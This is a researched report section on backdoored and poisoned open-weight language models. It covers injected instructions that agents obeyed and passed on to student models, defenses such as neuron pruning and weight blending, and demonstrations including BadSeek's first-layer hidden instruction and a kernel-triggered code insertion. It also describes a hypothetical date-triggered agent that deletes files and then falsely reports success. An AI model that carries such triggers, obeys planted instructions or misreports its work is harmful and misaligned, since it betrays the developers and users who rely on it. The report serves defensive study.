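A developer's own training can even add a backdoor that the downloaded model did not have. Many developers now collect training examples by having a capable "teacher" agent browse websites and recording what it does. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher sometimes obeyed them. A smaller "student" model trained on the recordings learned to do the same. This training raised the share of tasks in which the student obeyed the hidden instruction from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench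 and from 41% to about 92% on WebArena.

Screening the recordings helped only a little. The best of four safety filters caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any harmless ones, but it still missed more than the smallest amount of poisoned data that had any effect in the team's other tests. On the customer service data, the most sensitive filter caught 21% of the poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones, apparently because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such conversations normally contain.

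### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer who suspects a backdoor can first try to remove it with safety fine-tuning that doesn't include the trigger, but the results vary widely. In one set of tests by Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, this left average attack success rates of 1% to 3% in two Qwen models and a Gemma model, but more than 50% in two Llama models. The type of trigger also seems to matter. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was Shakespearean style.

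Iwahana and colleagues, most of them at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, then tried the indirect approach that *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* also proposes, adding a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then removing it. They also offer evidence about why this might work. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's internal activations and compared these changes for pairs of triggers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a literary style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. If several triggers work through the same internal mechanism, disabling it for one trigger should disable it for the others. The researchers caution that the similarity may partly reflect the similar outputs these backdoors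 produce.

Li and colleagues weaken individual neurons instead. Their program starts with a short meaningless string and keeps swapping its tokens until the model handles harmful requests containing the string much as it handles harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string and weakens the roughly 0.1% of neurons that differ most. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the real trigger, but weakening the neurons they affect disables the real trigger too.

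*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an averaging method called knowledge dilution. The defender fine-tunes a clean copy of the original model on a small trusted dataset and blends its weights with those of the suspect model. Blending should weaken the backdoor more than the ordinary skills, because both models have the skills but only one has the backdoor. The method also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, but blending accounts for nearly all of the effect. In one test on a DeepSeek model, blending alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.8%, while the definitions alone left it at 100%.

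| Study | What the defender needs | Attack success rate before and after | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, dummy backdoor | Knowledge of what the backdoor does | 55–93%, then 0–7% | No test |
| Li and colleagues, neuron pruning | Knowledge of what the backdoor does, plus a threshold based on the real trigger | 65% on average, then 3% | None in the main experiments |
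| Chen and colleagues, knowledge dilution | A clean original model and about 10% of the training data | Up to 100%, then under 7% on classification and 0–16% on text and code | One test, with 9–15% remaining |

These reductions are large, and the models' other abilities mostly declined only modestly. Li and colleagues' pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. With the dummy method, scores on a conversation test held up in Llama and Qwen but fell in Mistral from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

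The requirements are hard to meet because users may guess wrongly what the real backdoor does. Someone who downloads a suspicious coding model might guess that it steals passwords when it actually writes insecure code. In a test where the dummy backdoor produced insults and the real one produced harmful answers, removing the dummy did not reliably remove the real one. Iwahana and colleagues suggest installing several dummies for different behaviours, which would cost more and might damage the model.

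The pruning program accepts a string only if it works at least 90% as well as the original trigger. A real defender doesn't have the original trigger, so they would have to guess the threshold. The published results don't show how much a bad guess would matter.

Chen and colleagues designed dilution for a customer who gives an outside company a clean model and a dataset and gets back a fine-tuned version, so the customer already has everything the method needs. It could also suit someone who downloads a third party's fine-tune of an official release, if they trust the official release and have suitable data. It can't help if the original developer installed the backdoor, because then there is no clean original to blend in.

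Most of the dummy and pruning tests also used the same target behaviour, answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. This is probably an easy case, because the model can already refuse and the defender only has to restore that behaviour. None of these methods was tested on an agent that uploads passwords with an ordinary-looking command. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' code experiment, in which the backdoor inserted a harmless line into a program. Dilution reduced the insertion rate from 29% to 4% in Llama-2 and from 43% to zero in the original Llama.

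The lack of adaptive attackers worries me more for the table as a whole than for any single method, because an attacker can read these papers before releasing a model.

Chen and colleagues also prepared backdoored models to counteract the blending. In three models, the attack then succeeded 11% to 15% of the time after dilution, compared with 1% to 4% without this preparation. Dilution still removed most of the backdoor, but they tested only one adaptation of one attack on one dataset. Zhan's team found a much larger effect when they prepared a model to withstand ordinary fine-tuning. The dummy and pruning results will probably be worse once somebody designs a backdoor to resist those methods.

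### When processing activates the behaviour

Quantization is a poor way to remove a backdoor. After the weights were compressed to four bits, attacks still succeeded 69% to 88% of the time in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, and 52% of the time on average in tests by Li and colleagues.

A user can also activate hidden behaviour by fine-tuning or quantizing a model. Krčo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that quantization can do the same, using models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once compressed. A user who tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes or quantizes it therefore has to test the resulting copy as well.

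## What have public demonstrations of backdoored coding models shown?

Most of the persistence experiments come from research groups. Individual programmers and security companies have also built backdoored models, mainly to show how little effort it takes. They usually describe the work in a blog post, and some have put the model online. The posts report fewer measurements than the academic papers, and several promote a product, but the backdoors were added to the same models that users download.

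### A false fact under a borrowed name

The best-known early demonstration used a general language model rather than a coding model. In 2023, the start-up Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", as Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT*.

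Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting one factual association while leaving the others alone. Like LoRA, it adds a correction to a table of weights W, but the correction is as narrow as possible: one column of numbers, u, multiplied by one row, v. If k is the list of activations entering the table, the output changes from Wk to

```
Wk + u (v · k)
```

The method chooses v so that v · k is large when the model is processing the chosen subject, here "first man who landed on the moon", and close to zero otherwise. The model therefore gives the false answer about the moon landing and answers other questions much as before. In this case the trigger is the topic itself, so anyone who asks that question and knows the answer will find the tampering.

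Huynh and Hardouin wanted to show that benchmarks would miss the edit. They ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements, and the accuracies differed by only 0.1%. This is some evidence that the edit did little other damage, but ToxiGen was unlikely to catch the edit itself because it has no questions about space history. The broader claim that benchmarks can miss such edits is sounder, because every benchmark has a finite list of questions and an attacker can choose a fact that isn't on it.

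Mithril made PoisonGPT as a demonstration and publicised it. The school that deploys the model in Huynh and Hardouin's account is imaginary, and they don't report that the model misled any real user. People sometimes cite it as a real attack, however. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry for it, and Patrik Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites it as evidence that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild".

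The upload was still deceptive. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril admitted what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin concede that the impersonation was a fairly weak part of the attack, because it relied on users overlooking a missing letter, and only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload under the correct name. Mithril also used the demonstration to promote AICert, a tool it planned to release for proving where a model came from.

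### Instructions hidden in the first layer

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and some people argued that it was safe as long as users ran it on their own computers. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the programmer Shrivu Shankar described BadSeek, a coding model he built to show that running a model locally doesn't change what its weights make it write, even though it keeps the user's data away from the developer's servers.

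BadSeek is an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. When it writes a web page, it adds a tag that loads a script from Shankar's domain, sshh.io. If somebody published that page, every visitor's browser would run whatever code Shankar put there. When used to screen email, BadSeek classifies messages from sshh.io as safe, however malicious they are.

Shankar installed this behaviour in an unusual way. Applications normally give a model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The model converts the text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Shankar changed only the first layer. Write f for the original first layer, s for an honest system prompt and s′ for a version with a malicious instruction in it. He trained a replacement layer, g, so that

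```
g(s) ≈ f(s′)
```

The later layers are unchanged, but they receive nearly the same numbers as they would if the application's developer had typed the malicious instruction, so the model follows it like any other instruction. This resembles the chat template attack from the first section, except that the hidden instruction isn't in a text file that someone could open and read.

This design needs no examples of malicious code, because the original model already knows how to add a script tag to a page. Shankar reports that the training took 30 minutes on one A6000 workstation graphics card. The finished model has the same number of weights as the original and runs on the same software, with no adapter or extra code that might attract attention.

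BadSeek's trigger is fairly broad. Ordinary system prompts for programming assistants activate it, so a user who asked for a web page might see the strange tag on the first day. Shankar argues that an attacker could train the model to respond to just one system prompt, so that it would behave normally until somebody used it in the intended application. This seems plausible, since other researchers have successfully trained models to respond to narrow conditions, but BadSeek doesn't demonstrate it.

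Shankar also found that asking the model for its instructions exposed the backdoor, because its answer did not match the real system prompt. He thinks an attacker could easily train the model to hide this mismatch, though he did not try. He doubts that comparing the weights with the official release would help, since nobody can interpret the differences and a publisher could attribute them to a minor improvement or to rounding errors from quantization. Rounding would be an unconvincing explanation for BadSeek, because it normally affects layers throughout a model and Shankar altered only the first.

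Code review might catch a script tag that loads code from an unfamiliar domain, but Shankar replies that programmers often run code on their own machines before anyone reviews it. Shankar adds that an attack could be as small as a one-character typo in a package name, which would install the attacker's package, though BadSeek doesn't do anything that subtle.

The demonstration's main weakness is that Shankar reports no activation rates. He calls the backdoor reliable and shows examples, but doesn't report how often web page requests produced the tag or how often unrelated requests did. We therefore can't compare BadSeek with the models in the earlier sections, or check his claim that it otherwise behaves identically to the original.

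Unlike Mithril, Shankar openly labelled his upload as backdoored. Its Hugging Face page is titled *Backdoored Model* and names the original model and the tool he used to alter it. The hub counted 1,040 downloads in one month, but this is not a count of victims, since most of the downloads were presumably by people who wanted to study or try a backdoored model. The hub also listed three quantized versions made by other people, which may not include the original's warning.

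### A backdoor for one codebase

The most systematic of these demonstrations is Mada's, from July 2026. He works for AISLE, which sells an AI security system that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice. He put the same backdoor in five open-weight models from companies in China, the United States and Canada: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Granite and the older Qwen model use all their weights for every token, while the other three are "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token.

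Each model's task was to fix a security flaw in source code. For most projects, it only fixed the flaw. If the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it fixed the flaw and also inserted a line that prints "Hacked" to the system log. This harmless line stands in for whatever an attacker might want to add.

The kernel's code activates this backdoor, rather than a secret phrase. According to Mada, the model recognises the kernel from file paths and coding style. He trained the models to ignore other programs written in C and other operating-system kernels, such as FreeBSD's.

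He then tested every model on 941 prompts:

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Share with the inserted line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

All five models had these same scores. The unmodified models never inserted the line, so the insertions were not errors the models would have made anyway. There were no false triggers on 328 prompts, so the actual rate of false triggers is probably below about 1%.

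The perfect scores are less informative than they look, because the 463 held-out prompts come from only four files. Those files belong to the file system, driver, memory and networking parts of the kernel. Mada writes that the held-out result applies across nine parts, including cryptography and sound, but the evidence for the other five must come from files that the models saw in training.

The test may also have been easy. Mada prints two example patches, and both involve functions of a few lines, with names such as "fs_update", that look written for the exercise rather than copied from the kernel. The models reproduced the lines of the reference fix every time, whereas the clean 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in the previous section fixed about a third of the real bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The models might have learned to react mainly to a file path that looks like Linux rather than to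 the code itself. Mada does not report a test that would check this, such as putting FreeBSD code under a Linux path or the reverse.

Even if the models rely on paths, the backdoor could still be useful to an attacker, because real coding tools normally give the model the path. But relying on paths would weaken the claim that the models recognise a codebase "the same way a person would", and a broader claim that attackers can use any concept as a trigger would need other evidence.

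Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would approve these patches. He did not test this with reviewers, and a line that prints "Hacked" would be hard to overlook. He also writes that the inserted line is never the first in the function, where it would stand out, but it is the first line in one of his two examples.

These models were also probably easier to detect than Mada claims. A tester who picks coding tasks at random might well miss the backdoor. If one task in a thousand involved the Linux kernel, 500 random tasks would include none with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. But a tester who thought of trying Linux would need only one prompt, because the models inserted the line every time. Linux is among the first projects a careful tester would try, and Mada recommends testing in the places an attacker would most want to target. A trigger tied to a company's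 private codebase would be harder to find, though the attacker would have to know enough about the codebase to train the model.

### Ten examples, and agents with tools

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, reported an even smaller intervention in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which credits The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions. The model did this even when the prompt told it not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code with a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

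The first stage is a reason not to rely on adding "write secure code" to the system prompt of a suspect model. The second stage is closer to a real attack than BadSeek's tag or Mada's log message, because the output contains an exploitable vulnerability. But Digital Trends doesn't identify a trigger. If the model always wrote vulnerable code, it was poisoned but had no backdoor in the sense used so far, and ordinary security testing would have a good chance of exposing it.

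Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise. Mada's results neither support nor contradict this, because his backdoor worked perfectly in models with 8 billion and 117 billion parameters. If the finding holds up, it would be some evidence against the hope that more capable models will better resist bad training data.

In these experiments the model writes code that can do harm only when a person or another program runs it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *The Mole in the Model* about companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers to keep their data private. These companies have treated the network or the hosting provider as the threat, but the agent already runs on their systems with access to their tools.

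Several groups have explored backdoors that would suit an agent:

- The security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 and ran it in a coding agent. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, reports that it behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.
- Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* points out that an attacker can tune a model to respond to any phrase or sequence of characters. It also suggests a subtler trigger, a session that already looks like an administrator's work.
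- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied time-based triggers in *Sleeper Cell*, a paper cited in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). An agent with such a backdoor might delete files only on certain dates and then report that its task went well.

A tester who examines the model before the trigger date will miss the backdoor unless they think to change the clock. The false report also makes the backdoor harder to detect, because a user who relies on the agent's own summary would have no reason to check the files.

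### Cost, survival and adoption

The four demonstrations with the clearest public descriptions differ a good deal in what their makers measured.

| | PoisonGPT | BadSeek | AISLE's test | Paxton-Fear's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Five models, 8 to 117 billion parameters | Not named by Digital Trends |
| Trigger | A question about the first moon landing | Certain system prompts | Linux kernel code | None described by Digital Trends |
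| Target behaviour | One false fact | Script tag in web pages; trust in one email domain | Harmless extra line | Code open to remote code execution |
| Cost | No figure | 30 minutes on one graphics card | About $30 of computing; 14 minutes to a few hours per model | Under $100; about an hour |
| Rate with trigger | No figure | No figure | 100% | "Reliably", without a figure |
| Rate without trigger | No figure | No figure | 0% | No figure |
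| Further training | No test | No test | No test | No test described |
| Detection | One unrelated benchmark missed it | Asking for its instructions exposed it | No test | No test described |

Mada doesn't make clear whether his $30 covers one model or all five, but either way the computing cost is trivial. The agreement on this point is convincing because different people used different models and methods, and none needed an AI company's resources. The quoted prices exclude the time skilled people spent on preparing training data and on failed attempts. Still, Mada describes himself as a team of one, and Shankar made BadSeek over a weekend.

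That money pays for a backdoor that works on the day of release, but the backdoor may not survive further training. The password-stealing agents in the previous section show that a perfect initial score doesn't guarantee it will. For a company that plans extensive training of its own, the cheap demonstrations are therefore weaker evidence of danger than their headlines suggest.

The evidence that the model behaves normally outside the target project is mixed. Mada's 328 clean prompts were all requests to fix security flaws, and he reports no general coding benchmark scores, so he could have missed a broader loss of ability. But his result shows that a model can distinguish the target project from fairly similar ones, which is the harder part of hiding a contextual backdoor.

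None of these demonstrations showed that an unsuspecting developer would adopt a backdoored model. Mada notes that 84% of professional developers use AI coding tools, but that figure doesn't measure how many would install an adapter from a stranger. An attacker would have to make the model attractive enough to compete with official releases and thousands of other fine-tunes. Researchers can't easily test whether developers would adopt one, since a realistic test would mean deceiving real users and putting their software at risk.

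Paxton-Fear also works for the code-security company Semgrep. Semgrep's post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. It nevertheless argues that companies are taking a serious risk, because they have no reliable way to find a backdoor if one exists. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence that models are free of backdoors when nobody can search for them properly.

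flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. A user whose software accepts only the official file would never load it. This is a good answer to PoisonGPT and BadSeek, which imitate or modify somebody else's release. It has the same limits as any comparison with the official files, so it doesn't help someone who deliberately chooses a third party's fine-tune.

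The demonstrations also leave out the harder task of writing a vulnerability that looks like an honest mistake. BadSeek's tag and Mada's log message are nearly the same every time, which makes them easy for a model to learn and easy to find in the output with a simple text search. A convincing flaw would have to fit the surrounding code, so it would vary from one program to the next. Mada asserts that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, and the original Sleeper Agents experiment partly supports this, but he didn't test it. Paxton-Fear's model comes closest to producing a convincing flaw, but judging how well it worked would require knowing how often it wrote the flaw and how often the unmodified model did on the same tasks.

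## What has been found on public model hubs?

Security companies have been scanning model hubs for several years. Almost everything harmful they have reported is ordinary malware, which runs when a user loads the model or follows its installation instructions. No public report has confirmed a malicious backdoor in an uploaded model's weights, but few uploads are tested in a way that could find one.

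News stories often blur this distinction because security researchers also use "backdoor" for malware that lets an intruder into a computer. The "backdoored model" in a headline is usually a file containing such malware, and its weights may be normal.

### Malware inside model files

The best-known early finds came from JFrog, a software supply-chain security company. In early 2024, its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. Most exploited pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can also contain commands, which Python runs when it opens the file. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models were built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that commonly saves models as pickle files.

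JFrog examined the model goober2, which a new user named baller423 had uploaded. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to a server that let the server's operator run commands on that computer. To see what the operator would do, JFrog connected a decoy computer stocked with fake passwords. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

The uploader may have been a researcher. The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, and a user called star23 posted a nearly identical upload with a warning not to download it. But a researcher who only wanted to demonstrate the attack would not have needed a working connection to a real server, and other users complained that another of star23's models, which Hugging Face blocked, was dangerous.

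JFrog adds that most "malicious" payloads on the hub come from researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who typically prove that their code runs by making it open the calculator app. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that all of the roughly 100 models had real, harmful payloads. The news report *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) compares goober2 with "the other nine truly malicious models", which suggests that only about ten were clearly hostile.

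In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two more models with reverse shells and called the technique nullifAI. The models' makers had damaged the pickle data so that opening it caused an error, but only after the malicious commands had run. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither model. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours and updated the scanner.

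These two models probably didn't infect anyone. Their files used a compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, and neither model imitated a popular release. One model's name was all zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a campaign. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain compromises, lists the removal and the scanner update under "impact" and mentions no victims.

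### A fake OpenAI release

By May 2026, at least one attacker was trying to steal ordinary users' passwords. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Somebody then published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

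The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but its installation instructions were different. They told users to copy the repository to their computer and run one of its scripts. The script printed fake training output to look like a model starting up. Meanwhile, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and that command downloaded more code. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. The attack worked only on Windows and failed on Mac and Linux without showing an error.

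The malware asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it. It then collected:

- passwords and session cookies saved in web browsers
- Discord account data
- cryptocurrency wallets and their recovery phrases
- saved logins for file-transfer programs
- screenshots of every monitor

Stolen session cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password from a different computer.

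The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. That would be more downloads in a day than Alibaba's own quantized copies of its coding model had in a month. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated the numbers. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns. 504 combined a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits.

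The account names are evidence only about the likes. But the download count could also have been inflated, because it records requests for files, and someone able to run hundreds of fake accounts could have had a program request the files repeatedly. Even a real download did no harm unless the user ran the script on Windows. HiddenLayer gives no number of victims, and the figure could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

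HiddenLayer also found six repositories with almost the same script, all uploaded on 24 April by a user called anthfu. They were named after models people were likely to look for, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several GGUF copies of Qwen models. Since volunteers produce most GGUF files, an unknown uploader would not have seemed strange. A server used in the attack also hosted malware that connected to a known criminal control server, and The Hacker News traces that connection to a program used by a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns may be linked.

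The attacker needed only a convincing page and a script, so the theft would have worked just as well if the repository had contained no model weights.

### What the scan totals count

Scanning companies also publish totals that make the problem look much larger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company, in partnership with Hugging Face, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is nearly seven issues per flagged model. If each flagged model had its own repository, a little under 4% of repositories were flagged.

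Protect AI flags anything that could run arbitrary code, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a sensible policy for deciding which files to block. But the total of 51,700 combines malware with legitimate models whose authors used a risky format or feature, so it is a poor estimate of how many uploads are malicious.

JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of those warnings to be false. Over 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog was promoting a competing scanner and decided for itself which warnings were false, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Many of the warnings probably were false, though, because the older scanners flagged a common Python function that ordinary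 models also use.

JFrog's examples show how hard it is to classify these files. JFrog describes one model, MustEr/vgg16_light, as having clear malicious intent and complains that the other scanners marked it only as suspicious. But the model opens the Windows calculator, and it comes from an account that JFrog's researchers had used for a test upload a year earlier.

| Scan | Models flagged | What the scan counted |
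|---|---|---|
| JFrog, early 2024 | About 100 | Code that JFrog judged harmful |
| JFrog study cited in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* | 400 of over a million | Malicious code |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | 3,354 of over 400,000 | Functions that can run arbitrary code |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 51,700, from 1.41 million repositories | Any unsafe or suspicious issue, whatever the intent |

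The share of flagged models ranges from about 0.04% to nearly 4%, mostly because the companies counted different things. The lower figures better reflect the amount of actual malware, although they too include some researchers' tests and leave out anything the scanners missed.

Protect AI and JFrog also search for "architectural backdoors", in which someone adds a branch to the computations a model performs. This is closer to a sleeper agent, because the branch can respond to a trigger in the input. But the branch is visible in the file's structure, so a program can look for it. The checks the two companies describe don't test what a model has learned to do, so a model that passes could still have a backdoor in its trained weights.

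### Looking for a malicious backdoor in the weights

Confirming a malicious case requires showing that a model's weights produce a harmful behaviour under some condition, and that the uploader secretly put it there to harm users. PoisonGPT comes closest, but it was a demonstration, and BadSeek had a warning label from the start. The malware cases don't count because the harmful part was code rather than weights. In July 2026, Semgrep said there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, and that still seems to be true.

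How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody would be to find such a backdoor and report it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one popular download has a malicious backdoor. If a backdoor of this kind would come to light 90% of the time, then hearing of none should lower the estimate to

```
0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%
```

If a backdoor would be discovered just 5% of the time, the same lack of reports lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 49%.

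Nobody knows how likely a hidden trigger is to be discovered, but the chance is probably low if the trigger is narrow. Hugging Face scans files across its whole hub, but there is no comparable routine test for hidden triggers. Trend Micro argues that the usual security tools, such as lists of software components and automatic code analysis, are poorly suited to finding them.

Malware in a model file also leaves better evidence than a backdoor in the weights. An analyst can extract the commands from a pickle file and see which server they contact, and a victim may notice that money is missing. A coding model that sometimes omits a security check leaves only a bug in somebody's program, which the programmer would probably attribute to the model's ordinary mistakes. Even someone who found the trigger would still have to show that it was deliberate.

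There are some reasons to think that malicious backdoors are rare. So many people use the popular models every day that someone would probably have noticed a backdoor triggered by common requests by now. And a thief who can steal passwords within minutes by publishing a script has little reason to train a backdoored model and wait for its trigger to appear. The fake Privacy Filter fits this second argument well. The argument applies less to an intelligence agency or an attacker targeting a single company, who might accept more work and a longer wait to stay hidden.

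### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

The most suggestive finding in a released model comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents recorded an early account of the research in September 2025, under the title *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike described its methods in November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

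The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its published weights, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short, unrelated description of the customer in the system prompt, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 descriptions and five attempts at each combination of task and description, they ran 30,250 prompts per model.

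A second language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the responses to check its scores, and the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when it was given no description of the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase (27.2 divided by 19 is 1.43). The absolute increase is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

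The Tibet figure is less certain than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests. Each description had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 independent responses, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, so it would expect a few such gaps even if the descriptions had no effect. The gap it chose to report is probably among the largest, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the real effect.

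But CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), the Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance would not be expected to produce increases specifically for politically sensitive groups. Judging from CrowdStrike's list of phrases, each political phrase probably appeared with about a dozen kinds of customer. That would give some 3,000 responses per phrase, enough to detect a difference of a few points. A smaller 70-billion-parameter version of R1 showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the post doesn't give a combined rate for each phrase.

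R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the program in detail before refusing. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must come from the weights.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application, using several of the sensitive terms. R1 built a working site for a Uyghur community but left out any real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were less serious. The comparison is suggestive, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts, and the two requests may have differed in other ways.

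CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. In the best-known experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. In R1's case, political training would have to affect code instead, and CrowdStrike did not test whether it does.

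Some of the evidence would also fit a deliberate backdoor. The affected groups are ones that the Chinese government regards as hostile, and a small rise in an already common kind of mistake would be easy to deny. But it would be a strange backdoor, because the target behaviour appears on about 27% of triggered prompts and 19% of untriggered ones, whereas deliberately trained backdoors in the experiments on other models often reached nearly 100% with the trigger and almost 0% without it. Random flaws are also of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know which programs have them, and refusing 45% of requests from one group attracts attention.

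The innocent explanation therefore seems more likely, though the code is just as unsafe either way for a programmer who works for a Tibetan organisation. People who cite the finding as a confirmed case of sabotage are going beyond CrowdStrike's own conclusion.

### What evaluations of Chinese models tested

The United States government has asked for tests that might answer such questions. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, called for evaluations of foreign AI systems that would consider "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

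CAISI has since published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, but the results it has released don't include a test for hidden triggers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers performance, cost, security and political bias. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

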